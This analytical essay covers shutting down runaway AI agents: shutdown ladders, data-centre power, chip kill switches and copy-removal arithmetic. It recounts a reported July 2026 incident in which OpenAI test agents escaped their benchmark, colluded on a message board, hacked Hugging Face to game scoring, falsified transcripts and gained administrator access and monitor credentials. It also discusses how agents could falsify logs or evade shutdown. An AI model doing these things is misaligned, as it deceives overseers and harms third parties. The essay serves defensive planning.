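That is well below a threshold of 3.3%, so the investigators wait. But if a harmful agent can edit its logs so that they too look suspicious only 10% of the time, clean logs are no evidence that the agent is harmless. The chance of harm is still 5%, so the investigators should have stopped the agent. Their arithmetic was correct, and they could not have found their mistake from the logs alone. Keeping logs on a separate system is therefore as important for this decision as for a later investigation.

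The same doubt affects r, the chance that control returns. When a drone turns on command, its crew has good reason to think the link is working again. An agent that starts following instructions again may be back under control, or it may be complying only while somebody is watching. Waiting can also raise s if the agent uses the time to make itself harder to stop. A failed attempt to stop the agent may make matters worse, since the agent could detect the attempt and respond.

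The agent is easier to deal with than the drone in one respect, because operators can often suspend a program and resume it later with little loss, while a drone can't be paused in mid-air. If a pause costs $10,000, the possible harm is $10 million and q is 0.9, pausing is worthwhile whenever p is above about 0.1%. Operators can therefore act on the first warning signs without a precise estimate of p. A pause costs more if other people's work depends on the agent. The value of q depends on whether the pause reaches everything the agent is running.

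## What has to be stopped when the runaway is an AI agent

Before operators can pause an AI agent, they have to know what is running and where. A runaway drone is one aircraft with limited fuel, and people can usually track it and watch it fall. An agent's operators have more or fewer of these advantages depending mostly on whose machines the agent is using.

### Whose machines the agent is using

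| Property | Drone | Agent on its developer's servers | Agent on rented machines | Agent with copies elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One body | Yes | Often thousands of instances, but one company runs them all | Instances may sit under several accounts or providers | No |
| Known position | Usually | Yes, if the company's records are complete | The provider knows the machine; the developer may not | Partly or not at all |
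| Limited fuel | Hours | Only if the developer sets a budget | Until the money stops or the provider closes the account | Each copy lasts as long as its own machine |
| Visible result | Others can see it fall | Separate records can confirm that the process ended | The provider can confirm it for its own machines | Stopping one copy reveals nothing about the rest |

An agent running on its developer's servers is the most like a drone, because the developer can limit its time or computing power and end the run when it reaches that limit.

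When an agent runs on rented machines, the people who know what it is doing may not be able to switch it off. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a report from Brown University, describes a hypothetical firm that licenses a model's weights, adapts the model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased data-centre capacity. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and sends the firm false logs. The model's developer has no operational control over the adapted agent. The data centre could cut it off, but has no reason to suspect a paying customer. Nobody acts for several weeks, even though the agent is in one place and somebody knows where it is.

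An AI agent has two parts, and either can be copied. The model runs on specialised chips. A much smaller program, which could run on an ordinary laptop, sends the model requests and carries out the resulting actions. If only the program has spread, and every copy still calls the developer's model over the internet, the developer can disable them all by refusing their requests. This no longer works if somebody has also copied the model's weights, because the program can then use a model the developer doesn't control.

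### July 2026: an attack from OpenAI's own servers

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Some of the agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, a safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

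OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, played a smaller part.

The agents were trying to pass a test that may have been partly impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents had found a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but expected the scoring system to check their method. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.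 OpenAI's version of the scoring system did not check the method, so the attack gained them nothing.

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported in 2025 that some language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism in tests so that they could finish their tasks. The agents in July were hard to stop even though they showed no clear signs of such interference. When Hugging Face revoked their access, one agent attributed the errors to maintenance or heavy traffic in its written reasoning and concluded that it should wait for the service to recover.

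Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, through a monitoring system that uses AI to sort security alerts, and made it public on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company did not yet know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its own data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it connected its agents to the attack. As Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI learned of the breach about a week after it happened. Until then, Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems but could not stop them running, and OpenAI did not know it needed to stop them.

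The attack on Hugging Face took two to three days, and the whole incident about eleven. OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. The agents had reached the internet on 8 July, and Hugging Face dates the first action it could recover to early on 9 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own research systems on 19 July.

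Several actions stopped part of the activity:

| Date (UTC) | What stopped | Who acted | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 July | An earlier message board and the agents' login details | OpenAI | Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new board on 8 July |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | A large share of the agents on the board | Unknown | Other agents went on taking data from Hugging Face |
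| 13 July | The agents' access to Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Agents continued inside OpenAI's systems |
| 19–20 July | The ExploitGym runs, then the whole test | OpenAI | OpenAI began closing the routes the agents had used |
| 23–29 July | The research model and its relatives | OpenAI | One more version turned up on 29 July |

Hugging Face's lockout on 13 July ended the attack on its systems, and OpenAI (2026) also credits Hugging Face's security team with stopping it. Hugging Face needed help from Modal, a cloud provider, because the agents were working through a Modal customer's machine. The activity inside OpenAI continued until OpenAI stopped the test runs.

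OpenAI's first attempt failed partly because it cleared the messages but kept the model. The research model had been trained while agents were using the earlier message board, and deleting that board did not remove what the model had learned. Its agents soon found another way to build a board.

The sudden stop on 12 July is harder to explain. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed the agents, because the agents had not been discussing a time when many of their budgets would run out together. The eleven agents that the investigators ranked as the most important coordinators were all gone by early that morning. But OpenAI's timeline shows agents collecting more of Hugging Face's production credentials that afternoon and downloading its source code early on 13 July. Losing the coordinators reduced the activity but did not end it, probably because the remaining agents could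 still use the credentials and methods on the board.

The board also made an agent's budget a weaker limit than a drone's fuel, because a drone that runs out of fuel cannot hand the rest of its flight to another drone. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget.

Responders began stopping the runs five hours and 34 minutes after OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. If the agents had used those credentials to interfere with the tool, responders might have been unable to monitor them while trying to shut them down.

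### Six rungs and seven layers

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder, with the most precise and least costly at the top:

1. The developer or the firm using the model detects the problem. This fails if the agent hides its activity or nobody is watching closely enough.
2. The developer or cloud provider voluntarily disconnects the agent from the network and revokes its credentials. The agent may hold credentials that no human knows about.
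3. The developer shuts down the model. Copies may already be running on machines it does not control.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the facility. The operator may be unwilling, impossible to reach or compromised.
5. Authorities compel network companies to disconnect the facility. One missed connection can be enough to keep the agent online.
6. A utility, grid operator or government cuts the electricity. Backup power may keep the machines running, or the agent may be using computers abroad.

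The lower rungs matter only if the upper ones fail, and the upper ones may not fail independently. Colgan and colleagues note that a capable agent could deceive the people who would order a shutdown, falsify their monitoring and take over the systems that would carry out the order. Such a deliberate attack could defeat several safeguards at once, as a common-cause failure does.

Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji avoid a fixed order in *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They note that each level offers both narrow and broad actions. A network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the entire building. Disconnecting a single chip could do much less damage than withdrawing a popular model from all its users, even though the ladder puts the model first.

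For a responder, the practical differences between layers are who can act, who else loses service and what would count as proof that the agent has stopped:

| Layer | Who holds the switch | What else stops | How to check that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Whoever administers the machine | Usually little beyond the agent's task | Records from outside the machine show that the process has ended |
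| Account and credentials | The service that issued them | Everyone and everything else using the same account | Old keys fail, and no new keys or accounts appear |
| Model access | The developer, if it hosts the model | Other users' work, unless the block is limited to one account | The model answers no requests, and the developer can account for every stored version |
| Chips | Cloud provider or data centre operator | Other jobs on those chips | The chips are idle and the job has not restarted elsewhere |
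| Building | Data centre operator | Every customer in the building | Power readings and an inspection |
| Network | Data centre operator and network companies | All traffic on the blocked connections | Tests from outside find no open route |
| Grid | Utility or grid operator | Other customers on the same supply | The machines lose power, including any backup |

Ending a process stops the computing but leaves behind whatever the agent has already set up. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping the runs was therefore not enough, and in the first hours of 20 July OpenAI's responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

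Killing a process is external termination only if the agent does not control the machine's operating system. An agent with administrator rights could restart the process or hide it from the machine's list of running processes. Responders then have to act from a layer the agent has not reached, such as the software that manages the whole cluster or the machine's power supply. Some of the July agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI cluster, so responders could no longer rely on the cluster software either.

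Revoking credentials is quick, but it can be hard to limit to the runaway agents. Before July, many of OpenAI's research jobs used the same login details for the service that supplied software packages, so OpenAI could not cancel the agents' access without affecting other work. As a precaution, Hugging Face also began replacing keys beyond those it knew the agents had taken. That disrupts more legitimate users, but it may disable stolen keys that investigators have not yet identified.

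OpenAI withdrew the research prototype completely, which caused relatively little disruption because only a small number of its staff used it. Withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol would have cut off paying customers. OpenAI stopped the tests that used GPT-5.6 Sol but kept selling the model, whose public version has safeguards that the tests had left out.

OpenAI also had trouble confirming that the prototype was gone. Its staff reported that all work with that family of models had been shut down by 23 July, but six days later the company found another saved version, which had been handling little traffic, and shut that down too. If OpenAI could overlook a version on its own servers, an outside authority would find it much harder to certify that a company had stopped every copy. If anyone can download a model's weights, the developer cannot withdraw access at all.

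Disconnecting chips does not depend on the model's cooperation. However, data centre software often restarts a failed job automatically on another machine to protect customers from hardware faults, so the agent can come back unless somebody also cancels the job.

Actions on a building, its network connections or its power supply can work even if the agent controls every computer inside, but they affect many more people. Cutting the network leaves the agent running, so it may resume when the connection returns. Responders need to stop the agent's process before they reconnect the machines.

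The July response also interrupted work unrelated to ExploitGym. OpenAI initially blocked all outgoing network access from the research service that ran the agents, and it delayed training of its most advanced models. Gear Live (2026) reports that OpenAI shut down that service, which it also uses for training, on 20 July.

Confirming a shutdown can be difficult even with good access. In about 7% of the transcripts they examined, Wijk and colleagues found parts that agents had falsified. The changes were small and meant to fool the test's scoring system rather than the investigators, but anyone using those transcripts to confirm a shutdown would still have read some false entries. The investigators also had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

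Feldgoise and colleagues list what an official would need to know before ordering a shutdown: where the incident comes from, the least disruptive way to stop it, who controls the switch and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. In July, Hugging Face could not tell for several days where its incident came from. US lawmakers have proposed requiring AI kill switches, but a switch at OpenAI would not have helped Hugging Face until somebody knew the agents were OpenAI's.

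### When copies multiply faster than people can remove them

If an agent can copy itself, finding and deleting copies is a race. Suppose that the number of copies doubles every *T* hours and that defenders carry out a sweep, a coordinated search and removal, every *S* hours. Between sweeps, the number of copies grows by a factor of 2^(S/T). If each sweep removes a fraction *f*, the number left after one full cycle is the old number multiplied by:

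(1 − f) × 2^(S/T)

The population shrinks only if this is less than 1, which means:

f > 1 − 2^(−S/T)

If an agent's copies double every six hours and operators sweep for them once a day, the copies grow sixteenfold between sweeps. Each sweep must remove more than 15 out of every 16 copies (93.75%) to shrink their number. The six-hour doubling time is illustrative, not measured from a real agent.

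| Doubling time | Time between sweeps | Each sweep must remove more than |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 6 hours | 50% |
| 6 hours | 12 hours | 75% |
| 6 hours | 24 hours | 93.75% |
| 6 hours | 48 hours | 99.6% |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 50% |
| 1 hour | 24 hours | 99.99999% |

Near the threshold, a small change in the share of copies removed greatly changes how many remain. Suppose 100 copies survive a sweep, with the same six-hour doubling time and daily sweeps. If each sweep removes 90% of copies, there will be about 2,700 after a week. If each removes 95%, there will be about 21 after a week, and the expected number will fall below one after three weeks. At 99%, it will fall below one after three days.

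Sweeping more frequently is often more realistic than sweeping more thoroughly. Going from one sweep a day to two lowers the required removal rate from 93.75% to 75%. Defenders who can find only 80% of the copies could therefore reduce their number by sweeping twice a day, but not once. Frequent sweeps need standing agreements with the companies that own the machines, because there is no time to renegotiate access every twelve hours.

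The formula is too pessimistic in assuming that new copies always find somewhere to run. A large model needs expensive chips and has to transfer a very big file to each new site. Growth would slow as suitable machines ran out or their owners noticed the unexplained load. Even so, Colgan and colleagues note that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a copy are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have produced it.

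The formula is too optimistic in one way, because it assumes that every copy is equally easy to find. The copies that survive one sweep are likely to be the best hidden, so the next sweep may miss them too. If two of the 100 copies are on machines no defender can reach, those two could become 32 after a day and 512 after two days, even if every sweep removed all the others. Removing 98% of the copies on the first day would look like success, but the number of copies would keep growing.

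The number of agents grew in July because OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July, not because the agents copied themselves. Some of the new agents found the message board. After one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. OpenAI could have stopped the supply of new agents by halting launches, and any sweep that removed some agents would then have left fewer than before.

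That option is no longer available if an agent can move between companies. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. In the formula's terms, S is then much longer than T, and no realistic removal rate is high enough.

### The case that ordinary shutdown is enough

One can accept all this and still think that most failures will never reach that stage, because a runaway agent will usually be on known hardware under an operator who wants it stopped and can end the process or close the account. Colgan and colleagues themselves distinguish a loss of control from misuse and ordinary system failure, which "have owners who can be ordered to act". For a criminal using a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest measures as modest as blocking internet addresses or restricting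 access to the model.

The July incident partly supports this view. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still described it in September as the most severe activity of its kind that the company had identified from its models. Yet OpenAI and Hugging Face ended it by stopping jobs, revoking credentials and blocking connections, without having to cut the power to a data centre. OpenAI's ranking covers only its own models and the incidents it has found, so it cannot show how common or severe such failures are elsewhere.

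The view is probably right about most cases, which is a good reason for companies to pay for complete inventories, separate logs and staff with the authority to stop a run before they invest in more drastic switches. But rare cases can still account for much of the expected harm, and knowing which hardware the agent runs on is not enough if the operator is reading false logs, as in the Brown scenario.

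The agent also may not stay on known hardware. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that under current systems, AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will not escape their test environments. According to researchers it cites, better security controls alone will not prevent such escapes as agents become more capable.

A willing operator also has to recognise when to act. In late May, one of OpenAI's internal teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to ExploitGym, where they found agents using the board and moving through the internal network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI could have interrupted the run that day, as it did a week later when the agents' activity knocked one of its servers offline.

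## Cutting power, chips and networks

If an agent's operators cannot stop it in software, someone can still try to take away its electricity, chips or network connection. These measures do not depend on the agent's cooperation, but engineers design data centres to keep running when the grid fails, and much of the hardware also serves unrelated customers.

### What happens when the grid fails

A data centre replaces lost grid power in stages. Capacitors inside the newest servers respond within milliseconds, according to Occam Edge's *Dark Gigawatts*, an infrastructure-risk newsletter. Uninterruptible power supplies, which run on batteries, respond in under a second and carry the load while the diesel generators start. The main generators typically produce 2 to 3 megawatts each and can together run the site through an outage (Barnes, 2025, *Intro to Data Centers and Air Quality*).

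After that, the running time depends on fuel. Vantage Data Centers applied to install 40 emergency generators of 2.75 MW each at a site in Sterling, Virginia, according to the Virginia Department of Environmental Quality (2026). Together they could supply 110 MW. A large diesel generator burns very roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so all 40 at full load would use about 27,500 litres an hour, close to a tanker lorry's load. Running them for 48 hours would take about 1.3 million litres. Anyone trying to cut off power to such a site would have to stop fuel deliveries and wait for the tanks to empty.

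### Data centres that kept running

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways in which a US order to cut an agent's power could fail. Some are legal or institutional. The physical ones include the difficulty of finding the agent's computers and the backup power that keeps them running, as it did in two recent events when data centres lost their grid connection. Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, has had at least four such events since mid-2024:

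| Date | Cause | Load that moved to backup | Time on backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2024 | Lightning strike and repeated voltage drops | About 1,500 MW | Hours |
| 17 February 2025 | Grid disturbance | About 1,500 MW | Not reported |
| Late June to early July 2025 | Substation fire | Not reported | Several days |
| 22 July 2026 | Mechanical failure on a power line | About 3,800 MW | Not reported |

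The megawatt figures come from PJM, which runs the largest US grid. Power Magazine reported the duration for 2024, and The BayNet's figure of "several days" for the fire comes from Virginia's environment agency.

The fire most resembles a deliberate cut-off, because the substation could no longer supply the data centres. In the other three events the grid was still working, and the data centres disconnected themselves. *Mitigating Data Center Impact on Grid Stability* (Talukdar, Marti and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2024 fault lasted less than a tenth of a second. But many data centres count voltage drops, and after three within a minute they switch to backup power until somebody resets the system by hand. Cutting the grid supply on orders would trigger the same automatic switch, even if nobody at the site wanted to resist.

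Disconnecting a large cluster can also disturb the grid for other users. On 22 July 2026, 2,970 MW of data centre load disconnected from the grid operated by PJM. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM took nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within its limits, and McLaughlin reported for Reuters that the voltage disturbance was detectable from Washington to Chicago. A government that wanted to cut off a whole cluster would need the grid operator to reduce generation at the same time.

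Some data centres will barely use the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 planned projects, with 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that will generate most of their power on site. Closing a gas pipeline might stop their turbines but not their backup generators. In July 2026, the turbines failed at an off-grid data centre in Virginia, probably the Vantage site in Sterling, and it ran on diesel for 24 hours.

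To cut the power quickly, somebody has to disconnect the servers from the backup batteries and generators as well as the grid, which usually means working inside the building. A willing operator can do this without the utility's help. If the operator refuses, a grid cut-off may take days to work. With the six-hour doubling time used earlier, an agent's copies could multiply 256-fold while the generators used up 48 hours of fuel. Cutting the network connection first would stop them spreading to other sites during that time.

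### Chips that need permission to run

One proposal is for chips to accept a remote shutdown command, which would work regardless of where their electricity came from. A protected part of the chip would check the command's digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key could produce, and then block further computing. The command still has to reach the chip, so an agent that controls the machine's network software might be able to intercept it.

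The alternative is a licence that expires, in the form of a signed message permitting a certain period or amount of computing. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops. Some rockets carry a similar fail-safe. The licence issuer can stop the chip by withholding the next renewal. An agent that blocked incoming messages would also block its own renewals, but the scheme works only if the agent cannot reset the chip's clock or counter.

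Short licences stop an agent sooner, but they also make every user more dependent on the licensing service. The table shows the effect if chips renew only when their licences expire and the expiry times are evenly spread:

| Licence length | Average wait for a deliberate stop | Longest wait | Chips stopped by a 15-hour licensing outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | All |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 63% |
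| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 9% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 2% |

Renewing a chip's licence before it expires protects against outages but delays a deliberate shutdown. A chip that renews a 24-hour licence every 12 hours can keep running through any outage shorter than 12 hours, but it will also run for at least 12 hours after the issuer decides to stop it.

No major AI chip on sale is publicly known to contain either mechanism. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them, because attackers could exploit them. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. That could help authorities find an agent's hardware but would not turn it off. Data centre operators can already power down their own servers remotely,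 but an agent might take over the management software they use to do it.

Even if manufacturers started making chips that need a licence to run tomorrow, the chips already in use would keep working without one. To stop the agent, the issuer would also have to know which chips it was using, or withhold licences from many other users as well.

The signing key would be an obvious target. A thief could use it to disable everyone's chips, including those of hospitals and companies, which would stop healthy systems much as a distant transmitter brought down the Global Hawk in 1999. A runaway agent could also use the key to issue itself new licences and keep running while its owners believed they had stopped it.

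Splitting the key reduces both risks. Suppose any three of five people can together authorise a command, and a thief has a 5% chance of obtaining each person's share. If these chances are independent, the thief gets three or more shares about 0.12% of the time, compared with 5% for a single key. If each person can be reached in an emergency 90% of the time, at least three of the five can be reached about 99% of the time. But if all five shares are protected by the same login system, one break-in could expose them all.

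### Three options against an AI that has spread worldwide

Switching off a building or a set of chips is of limited use if an AI is running in many countries. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the US research organisation RAND, examines three more drastic options that might reach the whole world and that the United States could conceivably carry out alone and at short notice. It considers them only for an AI that poses an imminent, catastrophic threat to humanity and the US government, and leaves out local measures such as cutting a data centre's power.

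The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear warheads high above the Earth. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires and circuits. At its peak of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse could put 500 volts into a one-centimetre antenna, enough to destroy small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the field about tenfold, reducing the voltage to roughly 50. Large computing facilities may be among the better-shielded buildings, and nobody can know how much damage the pulse would do to them without detonating a warhead.

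The pulse from one warhead can cover more than a million square kilometres, but it exceeds three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The detonations would have to be spaced out in time so that the atmosphere could recover between them.

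The pulses could disable electricity grids and communications over huge areas, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable. His reasoning also suggests that the pulses could knock out the grid's long, exposed lines while shielded data centres kept running on their own generators, which would harm the people trying to stop the AI more than the AI itself.

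His second option, shutting down the global internet, would not destroy the AI but could stop it spreading and keep its copies from coordinating. He describes three methods:

- **Withdrawing routes.** Networks tell each other which addresses they can reach, using a system called the Border Gateway Protocol. If all the largest backbone providers withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the entire internet would become unreachable. The United States would need control of many companies outside its territory.
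- **Disabling names.** The domain name system translates names such as website addresses into numerical ones. Twelve organisations operate its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Stored copies would keep names working for a while, but after about a day most lookups would probably fail.
- **Disconnecting cables and exchanges.** There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

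Vermeer thinks the first two methods may be feasible, at least temporarily, but a complete physical disconnection is not. A capable AI could set up new routes or use numerical addresses directly, so disabling domain names might inconvenience people more than the AI. People would also lose services that depend on the internet, including payments, public safety and industrial control systems. Somebody would still have to remove every copy of the AI, without the internet to coordinate the work.

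The third option is to send specialised AI after the rogue one. "Digital vermin", which Vermeer credits to his colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves onto the machines the rogue AI was using and consume its computing power. A "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete it. Either could in principle spread as widely as its target, with less damage to physical infrastructure than the other options. But the vermin would also take computing power from the machines' owners, and an AI capable enough to defeat the rogue one might itself escape control. A built-in kill switch would reduce that danger, though the rogue AI might find and use it.

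Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other two options, but highly speculative. The defenders would have one substantial advantage, because they could give their AI entire data centres while the rogue AI would have only the machines it could steal. Even so, he does not expect any of the three options to work reliably, alone or in combination, and argues for prevention and for agreeing on responses before a crisis.

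His estimates for the nuclear option are rough, but his conclusion does not depend on whether the number of warheads is 100 or 200. His case against an internet shutdown is strongest if the goal is to eliminate the AI. A partial shutdown that slowed its spread by a few days could still be worthwhile if defenders could find the copies in that time. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes incidents in which regaining control is "extremely costly" from those in which it is "impossible". Buying time makes sense in the first kind. For the second, Gruetzemacher recommends investing immediately in resilience, to restrict what an AI could attack.

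### What real outages have cost

Nobody has deliberately shut down a large part of the internet or a major cloud region to stop an AI. Three other events give some idea of the cost, alongside the price of losing a drone:

| Event | Duration | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of one Reaper, various years | Permanent | About $10 million to $26 million |
| Amazon cloud outage, October 2025 | About 15 hours | $38 million to $581 million in insured losses |
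| Egypt's internet shutdown, 2011 | 5 days | At least $90 million |
| Strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf, March 2026 | At least 10 days of disruption | No overall estimate |

The Amazon outage began in its Virginia region when a software fault left the address of a database service blank, so programs could not reach the service by name. The failure then spread to other Amazon services and the many companies that used them. The insured-loss estimate comes from CyberCube, a firm that models cyber risks for insurers. Even its low end is higher than the price of a Reaper, and it leaves out uninsured losses. The outage shows how far a failure can spread from one shared service, but Amazon's engineers were trying to end it as fast as they could. Officials hunting for an agent might keep a service off for much longer, though they could warn hospitals and banks first.

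Egypt's government ordered an internet shutdown during the protests of early 2011. The OECD put the direct cost at about $18 million a day, roughly the price of one Reaper drone. That figure covers lost telecommunications and internet revenue but leaves out most of the harm to other businesses. It is a poor guide to the cost of a shutdown today, because far more of the economy now depends on being online. The rest of the world also stayed connected in 2011, whereas a global shutdown would leave no working networks abroad to turn to.

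The strikes in the Gulf were the most physical of the three. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reported that the attack knocked out two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region. Cloud companies divide a region into zones so that customers can keep working if one fails, but this protects them much less when two fail together.

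Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the outages affected banking and payments. An unsigned summary, *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026), says services were still disrupted on 11 March. The strikes damaged buildings as well as cutting power, so an orderly shutdown should be much quicker to reverse. The strikes are therefore better evidence of who is harmed when a shared data centre stops than of how long a planned shutdown would last.

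### Why the neighbours set the price

Shutting down a data centre to stop an agent may mostly harm the data centre's other customers, whereas an air force that shoots down its own drone over empty land loses mainly the drone.

Suppose an agent is using 200 of the 20,000 chips in a building, and each chip rents for $3 an hour. Stopping those 200 chips for a day costs $14,400 in rent, and stopping the whole building costs $1.44 million. Customers lose more than the rent if their businesses depend on the machines. If every dollar of computing supports $20 of other activity, the loss rises to $28.8 million, about the price of a new Reaper drone. These numbers are illustrative. A building full of research jobs would cost far less to stop than one that processes payments.

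How much disruption stopping an agent causes therefore depends largely on whether it has its own chips, accounts and network connection. Withdrawing a widely used model would be disruptive even if every data centre kept running. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that a withdrawal could interrupt businesses' daily work, and advises them to prepare for a shutdown.

### Smaller cuts prepared in advance

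A forced shutdown can be limited to one agent, so the enormous damage a global shutdown would do is not a good argument against all forced shutdowns. Before launching an agent, a company can decide which chips the agent may use, give it separate credentials, and install a network block that the agent's own machines do not control. In the example above, stopping the agent's 200 chips unnecessarily for a day, a hundred times over, would cost no more in rent than stopping the building once.

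Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has been working on a similar system. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the company uses an AI system to monitor its agents' written reasoning and aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Responders took more than five hours after the alarm on 19 July to begin stopping the runs, so automation could save a lot of time. But the monitor can make mistakes, as a rocket's autonomous destruct system can. It may stop an agent that is working properly, or miss a harmful one whose written reasoning looks innocent.

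Preparation also costs money, because keeping chips separate usually means leaving some of them idle when the agent does not need them. The 200 chips in the example would rent for about $5.3 million a year, so leaving a tenth of that capacity unused would cost about $530,000 a year. That is worthwhile if it avoids one $28.8 million building shutdown in about 50 years. Separating all 20,000 chips this way would cost 100 times as much, which is a reason to reserve the strictest separation for the agents that could do the most damage.

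Governments also need to prepare. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four exercises in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants wanted a detailed response plan and more resilient infrastructure in place before such a crisis. For a data centre, that plan would have to cover the backup batteries and generators, and somebody would have to test it with the grid supply switched off.

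Narrow cut-offs work only while the agent is still inside the boundary its operators set. The July agents left their boundary within a day or so of the tests resuming, so early detection matters as much as the cut-off itself.

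## Who may give the order

A cut-off prepared in advance still needs somebody with the authority to use it. For the drones and rockets, that person was usually easy to identify. With an AI agent, several companies and government departments may each control one way of stopping it, and it may be that none of them has the legal power to make the others act quickly.

### Commanders and safety officers

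When the US Air Force shot down its out-of-control Reaper drone in 2009, it owned both the drone and the fighter that fired, so it needed no other owner's consent and owed nobody compensation for the drone. It would also have had to answer for waiting too long if the armed drone had crossed into Tajikistan, so the same organisation faced the consequences of either decision.

The arrangement is weaker when the runaway and the interceptor belong to different organisations. In 1956 the Navy had to ask the Air Force for help with its Hellcat, and in 1998 Transport Canada had to ask the military to deal with the balloon. In each case both organisations belonged to the same government, but a company that wants another company's machines switched off has no shared superior and must go to a court or an official with the power to order it.

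A single chain of command can be slow too. The crew of the Reaper whose generator failed in November 2015 waited more than an hour to hand over the aircraft, partly because one director was unavailable.

Launch ranges deal with owners' reluctance to destroy their own vehicles by leaving the decision to a safety officer who has no stake in the rocket. Analysts set the flight limits before launch, when nobody is under pressure. An officer who does not pay for the rocket may be too ready to destroy it, but the preset limits help with this too, because the launch team can check afterwards whether its rocket crossed them.

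On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff found agents moving through the internal network but advised that there was no need to stop the run. They may have judged the evidence honestly, but they worked for the company that wanted the test results, which put OpenAI in the same position as a launch team that controls its own destruct console. A safety officer with a written rule to end the run if any agent was outside its test environment would have had to stop it that day. That officer could work for the same company, as long as the people running the test could not overrule the decision.

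### Rules for autonomous weapons

The US military's main policy on autonomous weapons, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, deals with unintended behaviour mostly through design. Its January 2023 version requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, to end the engagement or get further input from an operator. It also requires clear procedures for operators to switch functions on and off. The directive applies the department's principles for AI, under which people must be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

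These provisions largely call for cooperative shutdown, because they depend on the weapon following its programming or responding to a command. None of them requires separate destruct equipment like that required at test ranges. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but in approving a weapon they do not decide who may destroy it if it goes astray.

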